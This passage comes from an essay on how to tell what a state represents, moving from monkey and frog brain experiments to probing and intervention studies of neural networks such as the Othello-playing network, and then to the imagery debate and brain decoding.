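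The amount of information a state carries also doesn't show whether the state is wrong. Baker and colleagues compare two people who look at the same scene, one of them through prisms that flip the image from left to right. The person with prisms reaches to the wrong side, yet the states of her visual system carry as much information about where things are as the other person's, because the flip loses no information.

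The information is usable only if it also meets two conditions. It must matter to something the animal is trying to do, and later stages of processing must be able to extract it. Researchers often test the second condition with a linear decoder, which computes a weighted sum of the activity of many cells. The retina's output contains the information that distinguishes a cup from a shoe, but in a form that a linear decoder can't extract. Later visual areas can't add information about the object that the retina didn't pass on. They can only rearrange what they receive until a linear decoder can extract it.

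At this level, a representation can be wrong. The fusiform face area might respond to an electric socket, with its two holes and a slot, as it responds to a face. If correlation alone determined what the area represents, it would represent "face or socket", which is the same problem as with the fox. But if the area's task is to find people, its response to the socket is a mistake. The weakness is that the researcher has supplied the task, and usually the decoder as well. As with probes of neural networks, successful decoding also doesn't show that the brain uses the information. Baker and colleagues cite evidence that some of what decoders find in the brain has no effect on behaviour.

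Researchers normally show that a system uses a state by intervening on that state. Electrically stimulating the fusiform face area makes people see face-like features, and damage to the area can impair face recognition while leaving other visual abilities intact.

Evidence that a state is used also has limits. Stimulation usually affects a whole patch of tissue, not one chosen state. A stroke in the right place would also change behaviour, but no one would want to say it had altered a message. And a test of current use misses states that will matter later. Baker and colleagues describe someone who has memorised a sentence in a foreign language by sound alone. The memory doesn't help her when she hears the language spoken, but once she has learned some of the language, the same stored sounds help her to understand and reply.

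Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, since each serves different research. They informally polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 conference. Some visitors thought of representation in terms of use but published claims about usable information, and others thought in terms of usable information but published claims about information alone. No one reported publishing claims at a more demanding level than the one they thought in. The sample was small and self-selected, but the results suggest that readers of this literature should check which claim a paper's evidence supports.

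### Evidence of use in area MT

The standard example of evidence for use comes from the middle temporal area (MT), a region at the back of the brain. Many MT cells respond best to motion in one direction, and cells tuned to the same direction lie close together. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) describe three tests of whether monkeys rely on these cells to judge motion. Chemical damage to MT made the monkeys worse at the task, single cells were sensitive enough to account for how well the monkeys did, and stimulating the cells changed the monkeys' judgements.

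Stimulation provides the most direct evidence. *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction* (Salzman, Britten and Newsome, 1990) introduced the experiment, and *Microstimulation in visual area MT* (Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues, 1992) described it at greater length. The researchers trained rhesus monkeys to report the overall direction of moving dots. Most of the motion was random, and the consistent part was so weak that the monkeys could only just detect it. The researchers then passed a small current through an electrode among cells that shared a preferred direction.

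The current made the monkeys choose the direction that the cells at the electrode responded to most strongly more often. If it had only distracted them, their answers should have become less accurate overall, without shifting towards that direction. Later experimenters could therefore describe the effect as if the current had added some real motion to the display.

Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003), in *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, also measured how long the monkeys took to decide between two directions. They stimulated MT on half of the trials and compared these with each monkey's other trials. Stimulation made the monkeys quicker to choose the preferred direction. The researchers concluded that the rest of the brain treats activity in these cells as evidence for one direction and against the other.

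Some cells in MT respond to a combination of motion and depth, and *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions* cites work in which stimulating such cells added a signal for just that combination. Stimulating different patches of MT pushes the monkey's judgement in different directions, a range of effects that a firing pin lacks. Each push matches what the stimulated cells normally respond to, which is good evidence that later stages use the activity as information about motion.

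It is still unclear exactly what the activity is about. As long as a monkey keeps its eyes still, dots that move across the screen also move across its retina, so the activity could be about either motion. A researcher might separate the two by having the monkey move its eyes. In other cases it is much less clear what experiment would help.

### The frog and the fly

A frog flicks out its tongue at small dark things that move past it, most of which are flies. Part of its midbrain, the optic tectum, responds to such things and helps produce the strike. Baker and colleagues discuss experiments in which frogs hunted cardboard cutouts that were shaped and moved roughly like worms, just as they hunt real worms. If the frogs used their normal mechanisms to detect the cardboard, those mechanisms don't rely on features that only real worms have.

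So there is evidence of information and evidence of use. Philosophers nonetheless still disagree about whether the state means "fly", "frog food" or "small dark moving thing", and defenders of teleosemantics have at various times proposed all three. The choice determines which strikes are mistakes. Suppose the frog strikes in the same way at a fly, at an edible beetle and at a small metal pellet that someone rolls past:

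| If the state means | Fly | Edible beetle | Metal pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| fly | correct | error | error |
| frog food | correct | correct | error |
| small dark moving thing | correct | correct | correct |

The frog's brain and behaviour are the same in every row. Stimulating the tectum wouldn't show which row is correct, because each predicts that the frog will strike.

An appeal to evolution does not clearly settle what the cells represent. Frogs that caught flies had more offspring, but the flies were small, dark and moving as well as being food. One could say that only their being food mattered for survival, or equally that the cells were useful because they picked out small, dark, moving things in ponds where such things were usually edible.

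Egan thinks the purpose of an explanation determines which content to assign to the frog's state. A scientist who studies the frog's place in its environment will probably say "fly", while one who studies how its visual system works may prefer "small dark moving thing". Someone who believes there is a single correct answer could instead look for differences in how the frog treats flies and other small dark moving things. If frogs that had swallowed several pellets began to ignore pellets but not flies, and the activity in the tectum changed to match, "small dark moving thing" would become harder to defend. "Fly" and "frog food" would both still fit, but offering the frog a beetle could help separate them.

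## Content in the activations of neural networks

A neuroscientist studying a frog can record only some of its brain cells, and her electrode usually stimulates a whole patch of tissue. A researcher studying an artificial neural network can record every activation, change any of them, and rerun the same input. If experiments can settle what a state is about, they should be most likely to do so in artificial networks.

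Researchers who look inside networks often report finding a "feature". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the word sometimes refers to a part of the network, such as a single unit, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve in a photograph. The part of the network is a vehicle, and the property is the content that researchers think the vehicle carries.

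Many of the vehicles researchers propose are directions. The activations of a layer with 512 units are 512 numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point. A direction is a fixed combination of changes to those numbers, such as adding two to the first and subtracting one from the second. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers, which measures how far the point lies along one direction.

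### Training a probe and checking it

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model represents whether a word is a noun or a verb. She takes several thousand sentences with every word labelled and trains a probe to predict the labels from one layer's activations. The probe also does well on new sentences, so the activations carry information about the labels, but she can't yet tell how much of the classification the probe learned to do itself.

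The word "table" is nearly always a noun. If the activations only identify the word, a probe can memorise that "table" is a noun, even if the model never sorted nouns from verbs. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them.

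Hewitt and Liang measured this with control tasks. They used ELMo, an early language model, and 45 part-of-speech labels. For the control task, they gave each word one of these labels at random and kept it the same in every sentence, so "table" might always be labelled a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these random labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

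The table shows the accuracy of three of their probes, in per cent. The last column shows each probe's selectivity, its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

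The three probes were about equally accurate on the real labels, but the largest predicted meaningless labels almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can even reverse a conclusion. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But they were more selective on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

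Control tasks also rest on the assumption that any success on random labels must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on such labels, making it the least selective in the comparison by that measure, although another check in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper argues that if the success came from the probe alone, the probe should succeed whatever activations it received.

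Even a selective probe does not settle the content of the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that training a probe can be seen as estimating the mutual information between the activations and a property, and that the result depends on the probe and its examples as well as on the model. Mutual information favoured "dog or fox" over "dog", and probes have a similar weakness. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of a probe for politicians, which may pick up on people in general, or on politics, unless the researcher chooses the contrasting examples carefully.

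A selective probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information, so the researcher still has to intervene on the activations. She should say beforehand what will happen if they have the content she proposes. Suppose she pushes the activations for "run" in "they run" from the verb side of her probe's direction to the noun side. If the direction is about parts of speech, the model should now predict words that tend to follow nouns, while still treating the word as "run" and not as "walk". If its predictions only get worse, she has learned that they depended on something in those activations, but she still doesn't know what it was.

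### A network trained on Othello moves

The best-known attempt to take all these steps concerns the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A square can change hands several times, so you can't tell at a glance from a list of past moves who holds it.

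Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network, built like a language model, on lists of moves from Othello games. They wrote each move as a symbol for the square where the player placed a disc, and trained the network to predict the next symbol. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, and nothing in its input indicated that C4 is next to B4.

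One version learned from 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had simply memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's top prediction was illegal in 0.02% of cases.

They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares in every layer of the network, but probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% in the best layer. On a network with random weights, the same kind of probe was wrong on about a quarter of squares, so the probe couldn't work out the board from just any scrambled record of the moves. A weaker version of the worry remains, and *Agentic Large Language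 Models* (2026) still raises it. Training might have left the activations in a form from which the probe, and not the network, computed the board.

Li and colleagues answered this by adjusting the activations until the probe's reading of one square changed, for example from white to black at E6, and then letting the network continue. They had to repeat the change in several layers. In their layer-by-layer results, the layer after the first change restored the original disc, presumably because it could still draw on earlier activations that they hadn't changed.

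Li and colleagues scored the result by counting the legal moves on the altered board, taking the same number of the network's most probable moves, and comparing the two lists. A wrong move counted as two errors, because the network had included an illegal move and left out a legal one. Over 1,000 positions the average was 0.12 errors, or about one wrong move in every 17 positions. The network's original predictions, scored against the altered boards, averaged 2.68 errors. They repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for the original predictions. These boards can't have appeared in training, so the network can't have memorized which moves followed them.

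Whether the linear probes failed depended on the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each square "mine" if it held a disc of the player about to move, "yours" if it held one of the opponent's, and "empty" otherwise. Linear probes were right on up to 99.6% of squares with these labels, compared with at most about 75% with "black", "white" and "empty".

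Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between "black" and "white" and "mine" and "yours". But a disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move, and no single weighted sum can express that condition. Li and colleagues had probed for a description that didn't match how the network organised its information, and so mistakenly concluded that its representation of the board was essentially nonlinear.

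Nanda and colleagues could now flip a disc by adding a fixed vector to the activations of each layer. This gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. They also found parts of the network that used information from only every second move, and so from only one player's moves. The results are good evidence that "mine" and "yours" describe the states better than "black" and "white".

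### How coherent the board is

A person would reconstruct the board by replaying the game one move at a time. The network can't do this, because it has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. It has to work out the position from all the moves together, and it may do so with many local rules of thumb, as *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests.

A network can use local rules and still represent the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes earlier work as finding that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Local rules could carry out either step. But they would count against the claim that the network represents the board if they predicted legal moves directly from past moves, without using such a representation.

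Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer in which their probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest in which the network already had the right legal moves. If the network always derives its moves from the board, the board should come first. From about move 30, the moves often came first, and this became more common as the game went on. A simpler rule may be enough when only a few squares are empty and most of them are legal. Yet changing the board late in the game still changed the moves as predicted, with an average of 0.112 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves and uses the board in some of them.

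A high probe score may also be less impressive than it looks, because many squares are easy to guess. A square that nobody has played on is empty, and a disc placed a moment ago has probably not been flipped. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the Othello probes with predictions that ignore flips and use only whether anyone has played on a square, which player did, and how many moves ago. Only a probe's accuracy above this baseline is evidence that the activations keep track of flips. After this correction, the evidence for a board model is strongest when discs are labelled "mine" and "yours".

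A network can also produce legal moves without tracking anything. In Connect 4 on a very tall grid, players drop discs into seven columns that take a long time to fill, so a program that picked columns at random would make legal moves for most of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) proposes stricter tests of behaviour. If two different series of moves lead to the same position, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should identify the continuations that are legal after one but not the other. The random program fails the second test completely. Counting how often the top prediction is legal, as Li and colleagues did, tests neither ability, although their interventions do show that changing how the network encodes a single square changes its predictions in the right way.

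The basic finding doesn't seem to be limited to one network. Beckmann and Queloz report that *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended it to larger and more recent language models. The evidence against a coherent board counts mainly against the idea that the network uses a single board for every move, and it doesn't invalidate the results of the interventions.

### Information, use and error

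*Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's conditions for saying that a pattern of activations in a language model represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, and the system must use that information to perform its task. Harding also defends a third condition, on misrepresentation, because she thinks correct representation should help explain a system's successes and misrepresentation should help explain its failures.

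Probes show that the Othello network meets the condition on information, and interventions show that it meets the condition on use. The interventions also provide evidence about error. Li and colleagues changed the activations to the pattern for a black disc at E6, while the list of moves still implied a white one. The network then predicted moves that were legal only with a black disc there. Attributing the content "black disc at E6" to the activations explains which wrong moves the network predicted, which saying only that something went wrong would not do.

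Errors that arise without intervention would be better evidence. A researcher could collect the rare games in which the probe misreads a square, and check whether the network's illegal moves in those games would have been legal on the misread board. If so, the network as well as the probe would have the square wrong.

*Representation in large language models* accepts conditions much like Harding's first two but rejects the third. It holds that neither representing nor misrepresenting something explains success or failure by itself, so misrepresentation isn't needed to identify a representation. This may be right about what makes a state a representation, but errors still help us work out which content the state has. The three candidate contents for the frog's state, for example, differed only in which strikes would be mistakes.

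It is odd to say that the network's states are about a board, because nobody played the 20 million random games with discs on squares. The states can at most be about positions in a game defined by rules, as a chess problem in a newspaper may be about a position that never occurred in play. That still gives a standard for when the states are wrong, because the rules and the list of moves determine who holds E6.

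### From a board model to understanding

The AI researcher Andrew Ng took the Othello work as evidence that language models build models of the world, and linked this to a qualified claim that they understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network acquired a representation of the board that contributes to its predictions, but argues that calling this representation a world model doesn't establish understanding.

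Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects are connected, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it uses one internal state for many different descriptions of a thing. It understands the state of the world if it connects such internal states into facts and keeps those facts up to date. It has principled understanding if it finds a general rule behind many facts. They place the Othello network in the second category because it tracks changes to the board as the game proceeds.

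Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who compares the network to a climate model. A program that simulates the atmosphere may contain no variable for jet streams, yet a suitable classifier could find jet streams in its output. Few people would say that the program understands them. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the board is easier to find in the network than jet streams are in the simulation, since linear probes can find it, and that the network uses the board to predict moves. They also plotted the probes' directions for the 64 squares in two dimensions, and neighbouring squares appeared next to each other.

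The intervention is the strongest of these replies. Linear probes show that the information is in a format that makes it easy to extract. The plot also concerns format, and Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the network uses the arrangement. Li and colleagues had found a grid, though a more jumbled one, even in a network with random weights. Beckmann and Queloz are also cautious about generalizing from this case, because an Othello board has 64 squares and no hidden information, and the world is much less tidy.

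Their main example of conceptual understanding comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Templeton and colleagues (2024) studied it with a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that re-describes a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions chosen from a very large set. One direction responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers held this direction's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model kept writing about the bridge whatever the topic, and even described itself as the bridge.

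This is good evidence that the direction affects what the model writes about. It is weaker evidence about what the direction normally does, because the model never reaches such values in normal use. A state with the content "the Golden Gate Bridge" and one with the content "write about the Golden Gate Bridge" might both make the model keep writing about the bridge. To distinguish them, a researcher could make a smaller change while the model answers a question about an unnamed bridge, and test whether it gives the right city and colour without the same change making it bring up the bridge on other occasions.

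### Place and time in language models

A researcher can check every fact about an Othello game. Language models write about the actual world, and some of their activations correspond to facts about it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses a study by Gurnee and Tegmark of the Llama-2 and Pythia model families. Linear probes could predict from the activations where a landmark is and when an event happened. Along one direction in the activations, the values for events were in chronological order.

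Chen and colleagues (2023) then tested whether models use the information about place. As Williams describes the experiment, they trained similar probes on two older models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and changed the activations for a city's name. When they pushed the activations away from the values that matched the city's true latitude and longitude, the models became much worse at completing a sentence about which country the city is in. Pushing the activations towards the true coordinates helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already doing about as well as they could.

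The experiment adds evidence that the model uses the information in its activations. But the activations might represent patterns in text rather than the locations of places. People mention Lyon together with Paris more often than with Tokyo, so a table of how often city names occur together would resemble a rough map of the world. A model whose activations matched that table would also match the map, and disrupting the match could make its answers worse whether the activations represented text or places.

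The same doubt applies to a language model that learns only from text and produces only text. Bender and Koller (2020) illustrated it with an imagined octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. The octopus learns the patterns in the islanders' messages so well that it can take one islander's place in the conversation. But it has never come across a coconut, so Bender and Koller think it has no idea what "coconut" means.

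### Williams on text and the world

Williams asks whether structural correspondence, the theory used to explain why a rat's inner map is a map of its maze, could give a neural network content about the world. He agrees that correspondence alone isn't enough, and requires that the network also exploit it. To do so, the network's later processing must respond to the relations among its internal states, and its success at its task must depend on how well those relations match the relations in the world.

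He finds some evidence for the first requirement in work by Merullo and colleagues (2024). In certain layers, a model that was naming capitals seemed to add a particular vector to its activations to get from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector as the model was about to output other countries, "China" became "Beijing" and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". Adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases, so this is only part of how the model finds capitals.

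The requirement about success depends on the model's task. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it for a while, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail if its task were to name the capital, but succeed if its task were to predict what people write.

Williams uses the model's training to decide between these, much as teleosemantics uses evolutionary history. In the first stage of training, developers adjust the weights whenever the model fails to predict the next piece of text, whether or not the text is true. In a second, common stage, people compare the model's answers, and developers use their judgements to adjust it further. If people prefer answers because the answers are true, truth helps explain why the model answers as it does. A model trained only in the first stage has the task of producing probable text, while one trained in both can have the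 task of giving correct answers.

A model trained only to predict text could still represent the world. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, it might start from the true capital and then alter the answer. But experimenters have to measure its success against what it was trained to do. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues scored their two models against the facts, although both had been trained only to predict text. They also didn't compare the match with real geography to the match with patterns in text.

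He proposes an experiment to test whether a model exploits a correspondence with the world. Texts probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. A researcher could adjust a model's activations to fit either the real capitals or the common word pairings more closely, and see which change helps the model more. If fitting the real capitals helps more, the model exploits a correspondence with the world.

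The experiment is good, but the standard of success may be harder to determine than Williams allows. Human raters can reward only what they believe is true, so if they too believed that Warsaw was still the capital, they would reward "Warsaw". The history of the later training therefore fits both the task of telling the truth and the task of saying what the raters believe. This is the same problem as choosing between "fly" and "small dark moving thing". Harding avoids it by stipulating the task, which makes her conditions easier to apply but lets the researcher decide part of the content.

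Williams's argument is also limited to text-only models. He notes that some models receive images or control robots. Such a model can be wrong about where the sponge is, regardless of what anyone has written.

### Truth directions and belief

A researcher can also train a probe on truth. She collects true and false sentences, such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and "Kraków is the capital of Poland", and looks for a direction that separates them. Such a direction may not show what the model believes. If it did, researchers could compare the model's outputs with its beliefs, which would help them detect deception. Williams and colleagues list detecting deception among the field's open problems.

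But the direction might track how familiar a pairing of words is, which would separate these two sentences just as well. Negated sentences can distinguish truth from familiarity, because "Warsaw is not the capital of Poland" contains the familiar pairing and is false, while "Kraków is not the capital of Poland" contains the unfamiliar one and is true.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards that a state should meet, at least to a fair degree, before anyone calls it a belief. The first is accuracy, which means that the state should usually match the facts where researchers know them and can expect the model to know them. Accuracy can't be sufficient, because a probe may pass on the kinds of sentences a researcher thought to test and fail on others.

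Coherence concerns how a model's states for different sentences relate to each other. If a model's state corresponds to a confidence of 0.8 that a bridge is in California, its state for the denial of that sentence should correspond to about 0.2. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures in a network to satisfy such rules approximately. One of them might track the share of people who would agree with a sentence. If 80% would agree and the rest would deny it, the numbers 0.8 and 0.2 are coherent, but they describe public opinion and not the model's own view.

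Under the standard of uniformity, a model's beliefs about different subjects should be the same kind of state. If one direction separates true from false sentences about capitals, chemistry and cricket, researchers can use it to find out what the model believes about a subject for which they have no labelled examples. They can't do this if each subject needs its own direction. Herrmann and Levinstein expect actual models to fall between these extremes.

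The last standard is use, meaning that the state should affect what the model does in the way a belief would. Suppose a researcher pushes the state for "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" towards "false". If the model only changes its answer to "no" when asked about that sentence, the push may just have made the word "no" more likely. The result looks much more like a change of belief if the model also sends a traveller to another city to visit the Polish parliament, while its advice about museums in Warsaw stays the same.

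These standards apply to beliefs that consist of an identifiable internal state. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require one. On some of these accounts, a model believes that Warsaw is the capital of Poland if it reliably speaks and acts accordingly, whatever its activations look like. If such an account is right, the failure of every truth probe wouldn't show that a model has no beliefs.

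## Pictures in the mind

Someone who closes her eyes and imagines a beach may have an experience much like seeing one. Since the 1970s, psychologists and philosophers have argued about whether the brain state behind such an experience also has the layout of a picture. The main opponents in this imagery debate were Stephen Kosslyn, who thought it did, and Zenon Pylyshyn, who thought it was more like a description. As *A rat in the sewer* explains, Pylyshyn accepted that people experience mental images and questioned only the form of the representations behind them. *Perspective-Taking* suggests that the debate became so prominent because it was about how the mind represents things at all, not just about response times and experiences.

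A vivid experience and a picture-like format could each occur without the other. A brain might produce a vivid experience from something like a list of coordinates, or it might use a picture-like state without the person experiencing anything.

### Depictive format

In a depictive vehicle, the distances between its parts correspond to the distances between the parts of the scene they stand for, as seen from some viewpoint.

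Suppose a programmer wants to store a map of a small island in a computer. She could use a grid in which each square stands for a patch of ground, and mark the hut in column 1, row 1 and the well in column 4, row 5. Or she could store the line "hut 1, 1; well 4, 5". The line gives the same positions, and a program can calculate from it that the hut and the well are √(3² + 4²) = 5 squares apart. But only the grid has parts that stand for the ground between them. If she deletes half the grid, the rest still shows half the island, but deleting half the line may leave only the position of the hut.

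The numbers for two neighbouring squares don't have to be next to each other in a computer's memory, and may be on different chips. On Kosslyn's account, the squares count as neighbours if the program treats them that way, for example by always moving from one square to an adjacent one. Whether a vehicle is depictive therefore depends partly on how later processing uses it.

This also gives psychologists a difference in timing to measure. A program that crosses the grid square by square takes longer for longer distances, but one that calculates distances from the list takes about the same time for all of them.

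### Rotation and scanning

In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed a solid object made of ten cubes, and participants had to decide whether the two objects in a pair had the same shape. In matching pairs, one object was turned by up to 180° relative to the other. Participants took about 1 second when the angles were the same and 4 to 6 seconds at 180°, depending on the person, and their times rose in a nearly straight line in between. According to *On Picturing a Candle*, a history of imagery research, Shepard and Metzler thought that participants turned one object in their minds until they could see whether it matched the other. If so, someone whose time rose from 1 second to 4 seconds over 180° was turning the object at about 60° per second.

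Turning an object in depth took no longer than turning it in the plane of the page. This suggests participants weren't rotating anything like the flat drawing, because rotating a drawing in its own plane can't reveal a side it doesn't show. If they rotated something, it represented a solid object.

Kosslyn, Thomas Ball and Brian Reiser (1978) tested whether people take longer to cross longer distances in a mental image. Participants memorised a map of an imaginary island with seven landmarks, including a hut, a well and a lake, which formed 21 pairs, each a different distance apart. The participants then pictured the map and focused on one landmark. When they heard the name of another, they imagined a black speck moving to it in a straight line and pressed a button when it arrived. Response times rose almost linearly with distance, with a correlation of 0.97.

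In another version, participants again pictured the map and focused on a landmark, but they only had to say as quickly as possible whether the second landmark was on the map, without having to scan to it. Distance no longer affected how long they took. Kosslyn proposed that people could answer from a remembered list of landmarks without consulting the image.

### What people know about seeing

Pylyshyn had a simpler explanation for both results. People know that a speck takes longer to travel further, so when an experimenter asks them to imagine one moving across an island, they take as long as they think the real journey would. He called such knowledge tacit, meaning that people use it without necessarily being able to state it. Similarly, if someone imagines a yellow filter overlapping a blue one, the colour she imagines in the overlap depends on what she believes about mixing colours,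 so her answer is not evidence of coloured filters in her head.

He also had participants memorise a map, focus on one place and give the compass direction from it to another. Distance didn't affect their response times, although the question was about where one place was relative to the other. This is harder for Kosslyn to explain than his own result, because a list of landmarks doesn't include their directions.

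Kosslyn's side responded with tasks in which participants aren't told to scan. Monzel, Digard and Zeman (2026) describe one of these in *The diversity of consciousness*. Participants see a dot on a screen. The dot disappears, an arrow appears, and they judge whether the arrow points to where the dot was. Response times normally increase with the distance between the arrow and the dot. Participants are less likely to be acting out a journey here, since nobody has mentioned one. But they are looking at a real screen, and Pylyshyn argued that people can then direct their attention to real locations in front of them. The layout they rely on might therefore be on the screen and not in their heads.

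Pylyshyn also argued that mental images are already interpreted. As *Multidisciplinary Intersections on Artificial-Human Vividness* explains, a torn photograph loses whatever was in the missing corner, but a mental image can lose one object, or the link between an object and its colour, and keep the rest. A person who constructs a shape in her mind can't mistake it for another shape, though she might misidentify a real figure.

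This argument seems too strong, because people can sometimes discover things in their images. Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah (1989) gave people instructions like "imagine a capital D, turn it 90° to the left, and put a capital J underneath". They found that many people who followed the instructions recognised the result, which in this case is an umbrella. *Beyond self-report* mentions a related criticism, that an image can't add anything because the person already had the information from which she built it. She knew the shapes of both letters, but she may never have worked out what they look like together. Discovering the umbrella doesn't show that the image was depictive, since a program could also find it by calculating from the coordinates of the letters' lines.

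John Anderson made this point in general terms in 1978. A list can produce the same response times as a grid if the program that uses it is slow in the right places, so response times test a format and a process together. They may also reveal little about the process. In *Uncovering the cognitive processes underlying mental rotation*, participants followed instructions to use different rotation strategies, yet their response times rose almost linearly with angle and didn't differ detectably between strategies.

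The scanning and rotation results are still some evidence, because they fit a process that passes through intermediate positions. Someone who thinks the mind uses lists has to explain why a program working on lists would be slow in just those cases. Pylyshyn's appeal to tacit knowledge does explain the slowness when participants know what a real rotation or journey would be like and try to imitate it.

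### Maps in the visual cortex

If there are pictures in the head, they should be somewhere in the brain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination* describes the worry that it's unclear whether any brain structure could plausibly be such a picture. Kosslyn proposed the early visual cortex, at the back of the brain, which includes the primary visual cortex (V1).

Neighbouring cells in V1 respond to neighbouring points in the visual field. In 1982 Roger Tootell and colleagues made this layout visible. They injected a macaque with a radioactive sugar that active cells absorb and showed it a flickering pattern of rings and spokes. After killing the animal, they flattened its V1 and pressed it against film. The film showed the rings and spokes laid out across the tissue, distorted because V1 has many more cells for the centre of vision than for the edges.

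The monkey was looking at the pattern, so this doesn't show what happens in imagery. In 1999 a team led by Kosslyn had people memorise sets of stripes and compare them from memory, for example by length. Magnetic pulses to the back of the head slowed their answers more than pulses aimed away from the brain. The pulses had a similar effect when the stripes were in view. This is evidence that the area contributes to imagery, but disrupting a description stored there would also have slowed people down.

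A more specific test is whether damage to one part of the map causes a loss in the matching part of the image. Farah and colleagues (1992) tested this in a woman whose surgeons removed one occipital lobe to treat her epilepsy. They asked how close to an object she could imagine walking before it overflowed her image. After the operation, her answers implied that her image was about half as wide as before but no shorter, as Kosslyn's view predicts. But she had also lost half her field of vision and had lived with the loss for some time, so she may have imagined objects the way she knew she would now see them.

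Other patients are a problem for Kosslyn's view. Monzel and colleagues cite case reports of people whose imagery survived damage to V1. Some researchers conclude from these cases, and from pooled brain-scanning studies, that imagery doesn't require early visual cortex. They think a region in the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, is more important. Infobae's news report *Descubren la zona cerebral donde surge la imaginación* (2026) describes a study, led by the neurologist Isaiah Kletenik, of people who had lost their imagery after brain injuries. All of the injuries affected this region or its connections.

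The report compares the fusiform region to an inner screen that goes dark while the brain continues to process information. But the fact that imagery depends on a region doesn't show that the region contains a picture, just as a television's dependence on its power cable doesn't show that the cable contains one.

### Decoding and reconstruction

Researchers can also try to tell from brain activity what someone is imagining. KIOS's *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026) describes how Varun Wadia and colleagues did this with individual neurons. They worked with 16 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, and recorded more than 700 neurons in ventral temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. The patients looked at hundreds of images, then closed their eyes and imagined some of the objects. About 40%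 of the neurons that had responded to an object became active again, about as strongly, when the patient imagined it.

The researchers could tell from this activity which object a patient was imagining, and something about its size and angle. This is strong evidence that seeing and imagining share vehicles, but much weaker evidence about format. A set of firing rates can carry the information that an aeroplane is large and tilted without being arranged like an aeroplane, just as the line "hut 1, 1; well 4, 5" carries the positions of the landmarks without being laid out like a map.

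The results are easier to misread when researchers turn them into an image. Weber, Christophel and colleagues (2024) write in *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* that they reconstructed stimuli from brain activity. Their participants remembered the angle of a striped pattern for ten seconds while a scanner recorded activity in early visual cortex. The researchers trained a decoder on trials for which they knew the angle, then used it to estimate the angle on other trials. Each reconstruction is a single number, the estimated angle. Anyone could use that number to draw stripes on a screen, but the drawing would show stripes only because the person drawing knew that the number stood for their angle.

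For reconstructions that look like photographs, a decoder usually turns brain activity into a list of numbers, and an image generator trained on many photographs then turns the numbers into a picture. The generator has to fill in details such as the texture of sand or the shape of clouds, whether or not anything in the brain specified them. Similarly, a police artist can draw a recognisable face from a witness's description. The drawing shows that the witness's words contained information about the face, but the words weren't a picture of it.

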